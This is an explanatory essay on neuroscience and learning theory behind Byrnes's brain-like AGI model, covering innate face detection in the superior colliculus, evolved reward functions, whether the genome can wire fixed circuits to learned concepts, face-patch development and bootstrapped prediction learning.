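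Yu and colleagues expected the signal behind the colliculus neurons' preference for faces to come straight from the eye. They tested this by injecting a drug that temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay through which most visual signals reach the cortex. The preference should have survived if the direct route from the eye to the colliculus were enough, but the neurons nearly stopped responding to pictures of any kind. Since the relay has no known connection to the colliculus in primates, the researchers concluded that the signal most likely passes through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision. *Neuron* published the study in July 2024, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit*.

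This is a problem for Byrnes because he places the visual cortex in the learning subsystem. If the colliculus depends on the cortex to detect faces, the signal meant to train that subsystem seems to pass through it first.

*Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input*, a reply to the study, offers another explanation. When the visual cortex on one side of the brain is damaged, signals from the other side can inhibit the colliculus (the Sprague effect). The drug might have caused the same inhibition, so that the colliculus stopped responding even though it could have detected faces by itself. The reply also cites research on blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. This research suggests that the colliculus can contribute to face detection without the primary visual cortex.

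Because all visual responses were lost, the experiment also can't show where the preference for faces arises, only that something about the colliculus's normal visual activity in adults depends on the relay. A study of adults also can't show whether the preference is innate. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist not involved in the study, made this point in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, and said that the same result in newborn monkeys would settle the debate about development.

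A weaker version of Byrnes's account could be true even if the cortex does supply the signal. His objection to using learned patterns applies least to the primary visual cortex, which contains an orderly map of the visual field. If its basic responses to edges develop in much the same way in every monkey, fixed connections from that map to the colliculus could still detect faces.

Yu and colleagues provide some support for this possibility with a computer model. They passed their pictures through fixed filters that imitate simple cells in the primary visual cortex, and could then tell faces from other objects with about 80 per cent accuracy. A model based on the relay alone did much worse. This shows that early visual cortex carries enough information to detect faces crudely. But the researchers used labelled pictures to train the final step, which combined the filters' outputs, so the model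 doesn't explain how a newborn monkey would get the right connections for that step. Genes would have to set them, or some other signal would have to train them.

The colliculus may also respond to a face's expression, not only its presence. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) reported one group of neurons that responded quickly to threatening expressions and a largely separate group that responded later to fearful ones. Such signals would be useful for training social reactions, but the same doubts about their origin apply.

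### What cell types suggest about the genome's work

Evidence about the steering subsystem as a whole comes from gene activity. Different types of neurons use different genes, and researchers can now measure this activity in millions of individual cells. In 2023, several groups published complete atlases of the mouse brain and found the greatest variety of cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus contain far more neurons, but largely repeat the same types. Neuroscientists had once expected the cortex to be the most varied part of the brain, and one estimate gave it as many as 1,000 cell types.

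Chen and Macosko, whose laboratories produced one of these atlases, explain the difference with Byrnes's two subsystems. A learning region can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, because its content comes from experience. A fixed circuit for swallowing has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and the circuit for thirst has different inputs and outputs. Genes have to specify each of these circuits separately, which is easier if the cells involved are chemically distinct. Chen and Macosko report that a learning region with ten times as many neurons as another has far fewer than ten times as many cell types. In the steering subsystem, the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons.

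This pattern is what one would expect if the genome specifies the steering subsystem in more detail. It is weaker evidence that the steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain, because breathing, swallowing and hormone control might require many cell types even if none of them sent a supervisory signal. Chen and Macosko's paper has not gone through peer review, and it is not an independent endorsement of the theory, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and thank him for help with the writing. The cell counts themselves don't depend on his theory.

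They do cite more direct evidence that cells in these regions produce motivation as well as movement. Besides the experiments on thirst and nausea, they cite individual patients in whom stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. These are case studies, and an electrode can affect fibres passing through a region as well as the cells in it, but the cases suggest that the signals available for training are more varied than pain and hunger.

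### How evolution tunes a signal it never checks

Natural selection can shape a mouse's innate signals even though no circuit inside the mouse compares them with the number of its descendants. Suppose a gene variant makes sweet food slightly more rewarding, so that its carriers learn to find fruit sooner and leave 1 per cent more offspring than other animals. In the simplest model of inheritance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. A variant that starts in one animal out of a hundred will be in 99 out of a hundred after about 920 generations, although no animal ever receives an error signal about its taste for sugar.

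Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) turned this process into a precise problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They asked which reward function would be best for a given learner, if "best" means that the learner ends up with the highest fitness:

*r\** = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*) | *A*(*r*), *P*]

Here *r* is a candidate reward function and *A*(*r*) is the learner that uses it. *P* is the range of environments that the learner might be born into, *h* is everything that happens during the learner's life, and *F*(*h*) is the learner's fitness. The formula gives the reward function whose learner has the highest average fitness across environments and chance events. Singh and colleagues wrote about reward, but the same reasoning applies to the supervisory signals that train a predictor.

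The formula separates learning within a life from selection across lives. The learner tries to get more reward and has no access to *F*. Selection depends on *F*, regardless of how much reward anyone received, so an animal that received a lot of reward but left no offspring would count as a failure.

As Asterisk points out, a reward for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution therefore had to provide intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth and play. A learner that could already work out the best way to increase its fitness would not need them, because no other reward could improve on fitness itself. Real animals cannot work this out, so the best intermediate rewards for them depend on what they find difficult. A change in the learning algorithm can therefore change the best reward function even if fitness stays the same.

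### Simulations of evolved rewards

Singh and colleagues showed this in small simulated worlds. They tested many reward functions on a simple reinforcement learner, running it for a whole lifetime with each one and recording its average fitness. One world was a grid with food in one place and water in another. The learner's fitness increased whenever it was not hungry. Thirst had no direct effect on fitness, but the learner could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward functions penalized thirst as well as hunger. A reward based only on fitness would not have rewarded drinking immediately, so the learner would have had to discover through many failed attempts that drinking made eating possible.

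Another simulation shows why play might be rewarding. The learner got food by opening boxes, and had to eat it quickly before it escaped. In one version, the learner lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000. A learner rewarded only for eating could learn nothing useful in that time. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the learner practised during the first half of its life and was ready when food appeared.

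The best reward also depends on how long the learner lives. In a follow-up paper with Jonathan Sorg (2010), the learner could eat worms straight away for a small gain in fitness or use them as bait to catch fish, which were worth much more but took longer to learn to catch. The best reward favoured fish for learners with longer lives but worms for those with short lives, which would have died before they became good at fishing.

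These simulations search directly for the best reward function, which evolution can't do. David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) had already simulated something closer to natural selection in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated animals lived among plants, trees and predators, and reproduced if they gathered enough energy, without ever being given a fitness score. Each animal had two neural networks. An inherited evaluation network, fixed for life, rated how good the animal's current situation was. An action network chose what to do, and learned from whether the rating went up or down after each move.

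The first animals had random networks, so many of them rated starving or being eaten as good. Those whose ratings happened to favour plants learned to approach plants, lived longer and passed on their evaluation networks. Populations that could both learn and evolve generally survived longest. Populations that could only learn did better than those that could only evolve, possibly because an evaluation network that was good by chance could guide many actions, whereas evolution alone had to find each action by mutation.

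The evaluation networks did not keep improving, though. In one long-lived population, animals began to inherit useful actions directly, such as moving towards plants, and had less need to learn them. The inherited tendency to avoid predators became so strong that evaluation networks which rated predators as good could spread. They did little harm because the animals ran away before they could learn from those ratings. Selection acted on behaviour, so it did not correct a bad signal that rarely affected behaviour. If the same thing happens in real brains, some innate signals may be left over from earlier evolution and would reinforce the wrong behaviour if circumstances made them important again.

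Both sets of simulations show that selection on survival and reproduction can produce useful training signals without any mechanism that checks them within a lifetime, and that these signals can differ from fitness even when nothing has gone wrong. But the simulated worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose what the reward function could respond to, so the results don't show how evolution could build a detector for faces or that any particular human drive arose this way.

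### Useful detectors that are often wrong

A detector can also benefit an animal even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose that staying put when a hawk attacks reduces a mouse's expected offspring 1,000 times as much as running from a harmless shadow does. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a hawk is greater than 1 in 1,000. A mouse that runs when the chance is just above that level will almost always be running from a harmless shadow, but on average it will leave more offspring than a mouse that waits for better evidence.

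This is a sensible way to trigger an escape, but it produces poor labels for a predictor, which would learn to expect the false alarms too. Evolution might reduce the problem by selecting a stricter signal for training than for escape, or by adding other signals such as pain. But pain from a hawk's attack usually comes too late for the mouse to benefit from what it learns.

The looming experiments show both kinds of error. Mice run from a harmless disc on a monitor. They might fail to detect a pale bird against a dark background, since white discs produced no fast escapes, and they might also miss a bird that approaches slowly. Yilmaz and Meister also found that fast escapes became rarer when the disc appeared against stripes or a chequered pattern, so mice might also flee less often from a hawk that attacks through moving branches.

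Selection can reduce these errors only in conditions that the animal's ancestors encountered. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. For most of the species' history, day length and temperature changed together. Climate change has disrupted this pattern, but caribou still migrate by day length and can miss the best food.

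People have a similar problem with sweetness, which was a good sign of useful energy when sugar came mostly from fruit and honey. The taste signal still works as it evolved to, and people readily learn where to buy sweets. Refined sugar has been cheap for only a few centuries, while even a genetic variant that gave its carriers a 1 per cent advantage in the modern environment would need about 23,000 years to spread through the human population at the rate calculated above, assuming 25 years per generation.

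## Why fixed circuitry cannot use a learned concept as the supervisor

No sensory receptor detects another person's low opinion the way taste receptors detect sugar. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply she thinks he is stupid. He attributes people's reactions to such remarks to an innate drive to feel liked and admired, which is produced by a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But the neurons that represent Rita's opinion are in his cortex, and something has to connect their activity to that circuit, even though the activity depends on what he has learned about Rita, politics, grammar and the ways people hint at things.

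Turner raises the same difficulty about the concept of death, and compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. She could write a function that reads the trained AI's internal state and counts the trees the AI believes exist. But if she writes it before training, when the AI has no concept of a tree, she can't tell which of its circuits will come to represent one.

### The argument step by step

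Both examples rest on the same argument:

1. A learner forms a concept during its lifetime, after the genome has specified the fixed circuits.
2. The neurons that represent the concept, and the pattern in which they fire, vary between individuals and change as each individual learns more.
3. A fixed connection has to start at a place, and carry a code, that genes can specify in advance.
4. A fixed connection therefore can't read the concept directly.
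5. A learning algorithm could find the right neurons and connect them, but it would need a supervisory signal of its own, and something would have to compute that signal.

An artificial network shows why the location of a concept is hard to predict. Suppose one layer has 1,000 units whose initial connections are drawn at random from the same distribution. Swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the network's output, so before the connections are drawn, each unit is equally likely to end up responding to trees. If only one unit does, a wire attached in advance to unit 412 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on the right one. The network may instead spread the concept over many units that also help represent other things, and the wire would then need many branches, each with the right weight.

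The concept also changes over time. A small child has no concept of death, and an older one may think a dead person is asleep or far away. Even a wire that reached the right neurons in an adult would have carried a different signal during childhood.

Suppose a predictor receives input from thousands of neurons in Byrnes's cortex, some of which are active when he realises that someone thinks he is stupid. The delta rule would pick out those neurons if the supervisory signal were high on exactly those occasions. But a circuit that could produce such a signal would already detect what the predictor was supposed to learn to detect. An algorithm that sorts experiences into groups without labels might form a group for "people who think I'm stupid", but nothing in the algorithm would connect that group, rather than any other, to the innate drive.

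Byrnes concedes that a critic could reject his whole model because of this puzzle, including the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. He disagrees because he expects indirect solutions to exist. Turner adds that his own argument doesn't strictly need the hypothesis, because a cortex with some built-in structure could still form its concept of death in an unpredictable place.

### Is there an innate reaction to explain?

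The puzzle about Rita arises only if people have an innate reaction to low opinions. They might instead learn to want admiration because admirers feed, help and protect them, but Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt this. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it has no obvious effect on their lives. Byrnes would be much more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more to advance his goals. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but it varies greatly in strength, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. Byrnes expects such variation more in an innate drive, such as hunger, than in a learned strategy, such as scratching an itch with fingernails, which nearly everyone learns to do.

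These are everyday observations, and a learned desire could explain most of them. Children depend on adults from birth, so approval has consequences for them long before anyone notices that they want it. A desire learned from parents and teachers could extend to film stars who will never do anything for their admirers. Learned tastes also vary a lot between people. Byrnes may still be right that the drive is innate, but the argument about learned concepts only limits how an innate drive could work and can't show that one exists.

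Turner argues that at least one of three statements must be true. The genome may have overcome the obstacle in a way that AI engineers could copy, or in a way that they can't. Or it may have no direct connection to most of the concepts that matter to people, so that concern for family, for instance, has to develop from simpler signals through learning. Turner favours the third. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate fear of death.

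Turner is less sure than he was in 2022 that such concepts are "inaccessible" to the genome, the word he used in his title. That year, his estimates of the chance that the genome can reach them ranged from 3 to 8 per cent. In October 2024 he raised the figure to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. If engineers can decide roughly where a network will store something, a way to do so might also have evolved, though Turner says it isn't clear that the brain does this.

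### Searching for a concept with stored examples

A commenter on Turner's essay objected that the genome doesn't need to specify in advance where a concept will form. Suppose it encoded ten images of trees. Once the brain had developed, some mechanism could find the neuron that responded most strongly to those images, wherever it was, and connect it to a fixed circuit. The commenter used this example, without claiming that genes store pictures, to argue that a few rough constraints can pick out a concept without defining it.

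The idea is sound in principle, but it requires a lot of the brain. The brain would have to reproduce the activity that the ten images would cause, compare the responses of a huge number of neurons, and attach a connection to the neuron with the best response. A simpler mechanism could wait until the animal saw something similar to a stored image, and then strengthen the connections from whichever neurons were active. The stored image would then act as a crude visual detector, and its output would be the supervisory signal for an ordinary predictor. The fixed circuit would still read signals from the eye, which arrive at a known place, and the predictor would find the concept. The genome might therefore reach a concept indirectly, through a detector that doesn't depend on that concept.

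Death is harder for the genome to identify than trees are because it has no characteristic appearance. The commenter suggested that the genome could identify it as something that follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that many of these concepts are also inaccessible to the genome. Fixed circuits can detect pain, but most pain doesn't lead to death, and an animal's own death comes too late to serve as a training example.

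Another commenter argued that cultures understand death too differently for this kind of specification to work. The first commenter replied that people everywhere agree on the properties of death that mattered to their ancestors, for example that a dead lion can no longer kill anyone. This answers the cultural objection well, because the search needs only the best match, but it doesn't provide any examples of death that a fixed circuit could recognise.

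### Presetting some of the connections

Evolution might also preset some of a predictor's connections, as the commenter on Byrnes's post suggested for the flinch. This could help a newborn, but the preset connections would become unreliable if the neurons that feed them kept learning. Suppose a preset connection runs from one line in the cortex to the flinch. At birth the line carries a rough signal for approaching objects, so the animal flinches at sensible moments. After some months of learning in the cortex, the line is instead active whenever the animal sees a doorway, so the animal starts to flinch at doorways.

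An outside label would correct this. No blow follows the doorway, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the delta rule reduces the weight to 0.4 after one doorway, 0.32 after two and about 0.05 after ten. Without a label, the weight would stay at 0.5 and the animal would keep flinching.

Evolution could prevent the problem by also fixing everything upstream, so that the line always carried the same signal. The line could then serve as a supervisor, but it would be part of a fixed circuit and would no longer represent a learned concept. Byrnes argues similarly in his reply to the commenter that, even with some preset weights, genes couldn't rely on what any particular neuron in the learning system would come to represent.

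There could also be intermediate cases, in which learning refines a preset signal without changing what it is basically about. Edge responses in the primary visual cortex may be an example, but a fixed circuit that could read them would still have no access to Rita's opinion.

### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory, a broader theory that Turner helped develop. It holds that human values grow out of fairly simple innate rewards as people learn. Miller pointed to studies of twins and other relatives which suggest that values are partly heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to increase with age. He also cited brain scans showing genetic influences on the structure of every part of the brain, including the cortex. He took these findings as evidence that genes do much more than supply a few crude rewards at the start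 of life.

Heritability measures the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. If genes and experience vary independently and their effects simply add up, it is:

*h²* = Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*))

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that is due to genes. Suppose people's fondness for a brand of chocolate depends on how strongly they react to sweetness, which is genetic, and on their experiences with the brand. If the two contribute equally to the variance, the fondness is 50 per cent heritable, although no gene is specific to the brand. Byrnes made the same point in reply to Miller, noting that he likes a particular chocolate, river and neighbour, and that nobody supposes he has a separate gene for each.

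He also offered an explanation for why heritability increases with age. A child might have innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but she can't adopt them until she comes across them. By adulthood she has met more people, read more and lived in more places, so she is more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. Chance differences in what people have encountered then matter less, which lowers Var(*E*) in the formula. If Var(*E*) falls from 1 to 0.5 while Var(*G*) stays at 1, heritability rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

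The twin studies are therefore compatible with Turner's argument but don't support it, because heritability doesn't identify the mechanism. Byrnes's reply also leaves a large gap, since he considers it an important open question what kind of innate reward could make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism.

Miller's second objection was that the genome builds spines and hearts without being able to inspect the finished result, so he saw no reason why it couldn't build complex values too. But a spine doesn't have to connect to something whose position depends on what its owner has learned. Turner's argument is about that kind of connection and sets no general limit on the complexity of what genes can build.

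Miller's more useful point comes from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that the genome can leave out any information that every child's surroundings reliably supply. All children grow up among people, for example, and almost all see faces. Such regular experience might make a concept form in a predictable place, and a fixed circuit could then connect to it after all.

### Face areas in predictable places

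Face perception is the best test of that possibility. Adult monkeys have several small areas, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects. The patches lie along a groove in the temporal lobe, in similar positions in every animal. If they were present at birth, a fixed circuit could take its signals from them.

Face patches don't seem to be present at birth. For *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, researchers repeatedly scanned four infant macaques that lived with their mothers for the first months, following two of them from ten days old to more than two years. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017), which describes the experiment in which carers wore welder's masks, reports that the patches were absent at birth and emerged gradually over five or six months.

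That experiment compared three monkeys raised without seeing faces to four raised normally. The face-deprived monkeys lived behind a curtain, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Staff played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers. They saw faces only in some of the pictures shown during tests, which took at most two hours a week and included no faces until the monkeys were at least 90 days old.

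Arcaro and colleagues then scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them blocks of pictures of faces, hands and other objects. The normally raised monkeys consistently had four or five face patches. In the deprived monkeys, the responses to faces were weak, inconsistent or absent. The researchers also compared each monkey's pattern of face responses across sessions. When they excluded the parts of the region that preferred objects, the average correlation between sessions was 0.72 in the normally raised monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. The deprived monkeys' responses to hands, however, were strong and in roughly the usual place.

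*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* explains how the positions could be so regular without a gene for faces. At birth, the visual cortex already contains orderly maps of the visual field. The parts that represent the centre of gaze favour small, curved shapes, and those that represent the edges of the visual field favour large, straight ones. Young monkeys look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the same parts, which become specialised for them. Scenes fill the whole visual field and affect other parts.

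The same process can produce areas for categories that the brain did not evolve to recognise. Literate people, unlike illiterate people, have an area for text in a predictable place. Children who played Pokémon a lot developed areas that respond to its characters, and young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed areas for symbols. Genes may therefore determine roughly where a specialised area can form, while experience determines what it responds to. A fixed connection from the usual position of a face patch would carry a good signal for faces only in an animal that had seen faces, and only after several months.

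### Objections to the face experiment

A critic could argue that the deprived monkeys were born with face patches that withered from lack of use. If so, a fixed circuit could still rely on those patches in wild monkeys, which always see faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such patches in newborns. The early versions of these areas respond more to faces than to scenes, but equally to faces and other objects. They also object that a theory of innate patches that disappear without experience is almost impossible to refute.

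The scans can't rule out a less visible innate preference. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* cites a study that found individual face-selective neurons in macaques at five and a half weeks, long before scans could show whole patches. The review suggests that these neurons may be responding to simpler features common in faces. Work on an artificial network supports the idea that general visual features can partly account for face recognition. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, only on pictures without faces. The network still developed parts that responded selectively to faces, although they were less specialised than usual, and it could tell faces apart about as well as usual. Weak responses to faces in a deprived monkey therefore don't have to come from an innate template.

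The monkeys' behaviour supports the same conclusion. In 19 pictures with prominent faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues also reread Sugita's results and found that his deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. But Arcaro and colleagues couldn't have detected a preference that faded within the first 90 days.

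Research on blind people is harder to fit into this account. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained adults blind from birth to recognise faces with a device that turns images into sounds. The trained faces produced stronger responses than other categories in the fusiform gyrus, a part of the temporal lobe that responds to faces in sighted people. In their review, Arcaro and Livingstone explain earlier results of this kind by proposing that maps from different senses line up. Whatever the explanation, the layout of the cortex evidently depends less on vision than one might expect.

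This weakens one of Turner's arguments against the idea that the concept of a person forms at a predictable position relative to simpler visual areas, where a fixed circuit could look for it. Turner argued that blind people's brains are organised so differently that the circuit would miss the concept, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. But if blind people's face areas form in the usual place, their concept of a person might too.

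A concept can form in a predictable region of the cortex without being readable by fixed circuitry. Byrnes accepts that most people's concept of death forms in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre, but he doubts that the same individual neurons represent it. A face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A connection that added up all their activity could indicate that a face was present, which might be useful for training an older infant. But the total wouldn't distinguish Rita's face from a friend's, let alone represent what Rita thinks. Fixed circuitry could therefore plausibly use the layout of the cortex to detect broad visual categories such as faces, but the layout would help little with social judgments.

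### A smile and the concept of happiness

Everyday language often uses the same word for an innate reaction and a learned concept, so the difference is easy to overlook. Byrnes separates the two in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, which discusses a long dispute between these psychologists. Ekman argued that some facial expressions occur in every culture. Barrett argues that people learn emotion concepts such as "anger" and "happiness", and that these concepts can differ between cultures.

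The two sides have used different tests. Ekman told the Fore people of New Guinea stories about an emotion and asked which photograph of a face fitted. If people do better than chance, expressions can't be entirely arbitrary conventions. But the stories also introduce the researcher's own category, so the test can't show that people already had it. Barrett's group asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles without giving them categories. If the piles don't match the English emotion words, those categories aren't universal. But people can sort faces differently and still smile for the same reasons, so both results can be true.

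Byrnes compares the dispute to anatomy. Everyone has the same bones in the hand, but languages divide the body differently. One Amazonian language has a word for the part of the back from mid-chest to the upper waist, but English has no everyday word for it. In his theory, the steering subsystem contains innate behaviours, such as the Duchenne smile, an involuntary smile that also tightens the muscles around the eyes. The concept of happiness forms in the cortex and can include whatever a person has learned about pleasure, success or weddings.

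When a fixed circuit produces an innate smile, it can also send a supervisory signal, from which a predictor can learn which contexts usually come before a smile. If smiles often follow when the learned concept of happiness is active, the delta rule will give that concept weight, and eventually the thought of a happy occasion may be enough to bring on a smile. But the fixed circuit couldn't have used the concept to produce the first smile, because a baby smiles before it knows what happiness is. Byrnes notes that blind babies also smile when one would expect them to, so they can't have learned to smile by copying other people's faces.

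Barrett told Byrnes that he had exaggerated the view she opposes, and that she would also reject some weaker versions of it. Byrnes isn't sure whether she would accept that any smile is innate. But she does accept that people have some universal innate behaviours, including vomiting and fainting, and vomiting would illustrate the point equally well. A circuit that makes people vomit can train a predictor to recognise bad food, even in someone who has never learned a word or concept for disgust.

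### What the argument rules out

A supervisory signal has to be available on a known line from the start of training. It also has to be independent enough that the learner can't change it to match its own output. A learned concept usually fails the first requirement when the supervisor is a fixed circuit in the same brain.

It can also fail the second. Even if the concept "Rita thinks I'm stupid" were connected to the circuit that punishes Byrnes when people think little of him, he could avoid the punishment by learning to interpret every insult as a joke. Rita's later behaviour might contradict his expectations and correct him, but only if she gave him clear enough evidence. Miller suspects that evolution has made innate rewards hard to manipulate, partly because other people would take advantage of any that weren't. The extreme case of a manipulable signal would be a predictor's own current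 output used as its only label.

How complex a signal is doesn't determine whether it can serve as a supervisor. A fixed circuit could in principle carry out a very complicated calculation, and a predictor could train on the result if it left the circuit on a known line. The human genome, with about 3 billion base pairs or 750 megabytes of data, is too small to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses one by one, but a short set of instructions can build something elaborate. A learned concept, such as the smell of one particular tree, can be much simpler and still be unusable. Engineers can use a learned concept as a supervisor if they first finish training the model that contains it and then connect the model's output to a different learner.

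The argument also allows learned concepts to influence innate reactions by serving as inputs to a predictor. Some commenters on Turner's essay proposed that innate circuits access concepts through the state of the body. The thought of an armed stranger can make the heart race, and old circuits in the brainstem can detect a racing heart. Turner asked for evidence that the genome accesses abstract concepts this way. Even if it does, the circuits detect the racing heart, and something must have trained the brain to make the heart race at the thought of the stranger.

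The genome can specify where a predictor sends its output, even though it can't specify which inputs the predictor will learn to use. If a cruder signal has first trained the predictor, a fixed circuit can therefore receive information that depends on a learned concept through a connection whose meaning is known from the start.

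## Predictions that serve as their own training targets

A predictor whose only training target is its own output never has an error to learn from. Its estimate of the chance of a blow would stay where it started, whether at 0.1 or 0.9, however many blows the golfer suffered.

A learner can use its own predictions as training targets if an outside signal occasionally corrects them. Much of reinforcement learning works this way, and Byrnes thinks much of the brain does too.

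### Wishful thinking

Reward can make a learner worse if it trains the same interpretations it depends on. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* (RL stands for reinforcement learning), Byrnes discusses how rewarding it is to open a report card and find top grades. The brainstem can't read, so this reward depends on how the cortex interprets the card. Suppose a student gets a C but her cortex misreads it as an A. She gets the reward anyway, and if reward also trained the parts of her cortex that do the reading, it would strengthen the mistake until, after enough report cards, she read every grade as an A.

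Byrnes calls this wishful thinking. He concludes that the brain trains low-level perception on sensory prediction error, which doesn't depend on what the student would like to see, and uses reward to choose thoughts and actions.

The argument applies only if the learner's own model helps to compute the reward. Byrnes withdrew his original example, enjoying an ocean view, because he thinks the superior colliculus rates scenery by fixed rules. A commenter objected that DeepMind's Atari-playing program learned to see from reward alone and played well. Byrnes replied that its reward came from the game's score, which the program couldn't raise by misreading the screen.

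The commenter also argued that rewards computed inside the brain would improve perception as long as they were roughly right. But in the misread report card example, the mistaken perception makes the reward wrong too. Byrnes added that a game-playing program can tolerate delusions during training because it restarts after falling into a snake pit, whereas an animal dies. He accepts that reward affects perception indirectly, by directing attention. He thinks perception learns faster where attention goes, which could explain why experts see things that beginners miss.

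### Deferring and overriding

Byrnes's long-term predictor is a short-term predictor in a loop that fixed circuitry can interrupt. His main example is the production of digestive enzymes, which should begin before food arrives. A fixed circuit sits between the predictor and the glands and follows three rules:

- Most of the time, it passes the predictor's output on to the glands and sends the same value back as the supervisory signal. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode.
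- If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the circuit ignores the predictor, orders more enzyme and sends that higher value back.
- If enzyme production has continued for a long time and no food has come, the circuit ignores the predictor, stops production and sends back a low value.

The second and third rules are overrides. They only require the circuit to detect food in the mouth, measure enzyme levels and keep track of time.

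Suppose the predictor has two context lines, one for the smell of food and one for a plan to eat. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.4, and an output of 1 means full production. Each row of the table shows one update.

| Moment | Smell | Plan | Output | Supervisory signal | Error | Smell weight afterwards | Plan weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first meal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (defer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
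| First bite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (override) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Waiting for the second meal | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 (defer) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First bite | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 (override) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Passing a restaurant | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 (defer) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Still no food | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 (override) | −0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Waiting for the third meal | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 (defer) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
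| First bite | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 (override) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The first bite raises both weights, so production begins before the second meal. It also begins outside the restaurant, where the smell alone produces an output of 0.48. The override that ends this false alarm reduces only the smell's weight. If meals and false alarms keep alternating, the smell's weight falls towards 0 and the plan's weight rises towards 1.

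In the table, the predictor learns only from the four overrides. It learns nothing while the circuit defers to it and the context stays the same.

### How the prediction reaches back in time

Several commenters on Byrnes's post were puzzled that a short-term predictor, which learns what its supervisory signal will be about 0.3 seconds later, would start enzyme production minutes before a meal. Byrnes replied that the same weights produce the output throughout the wait. If the context is the same four minutes before the first bite as it is 0.3 seconds before, the learning rule can't raise the output at one time without raising it at the other.

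The predictor also learns between overrides, when the context changes. Suppose a woman takes a bus to a restaurant, and the predictor's output rises from 0.2 on the bus to 0.8 as she walks in. For a moment, the circuit sends back 0.8 as the correct value for the context 0.3 seconds earlier. The error is 0.6, so the lines that were active on the bus gain weight, even though she hasn't eaten anything. This target is called bootstrapped because it is built partly from the learner's own later prediction. It is useful because the later prediction uses newer information.

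Byrnes thinks a story by the psychiatrist David Burns may describe a real case. Burns was afraid of heights as a schoolboy, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then suddenly felt calm, and afterwards he enjoyed climbing ladders. In Byrnes's interpretation, Burns's predictors kept triggering fear because nothing in the context changed, until a brainstem circuit imposed calm and so retrained them. A single childhood memory can't confirm this, and Burns may have just noticed that nothing bad was happening. But the theory implies that someone who leaves the ladder the instant the fear stops should benefit less than someone who stays for another five or ten seconds, because the retraining happens during those seconds.

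Byrnes has only worked through the algorithm in his head. One commenter pointed out that an output that repeats every 0.3 seconds matches itself 0.3 seconds later, just as a steady output does, so the loop might oscillate. Byrnes answered that an unchanging context produces an unchanging output unless the weights change, and that he expects them to change slowly. The commenter replied that neurons can fire rhythmically in response to steady input, and that a slow learner would gain little from brief overrides. Byrnes thinks most overrides last several seconds and that the brain can replay important ones later. A simulation could at least show whether the loop is stable under his assumptions.

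### Temporal-difference learning

Engineers already had a method that uses bootstrapped targets, temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988. After each step, the learner updates its estimate as follows:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimated future reward from the current situation *s*, *s′* is the next situation, and *r* is the reward received on the way there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The target, *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), combines a reward from outside the learner with the learner's own discounted estimate of future reward.

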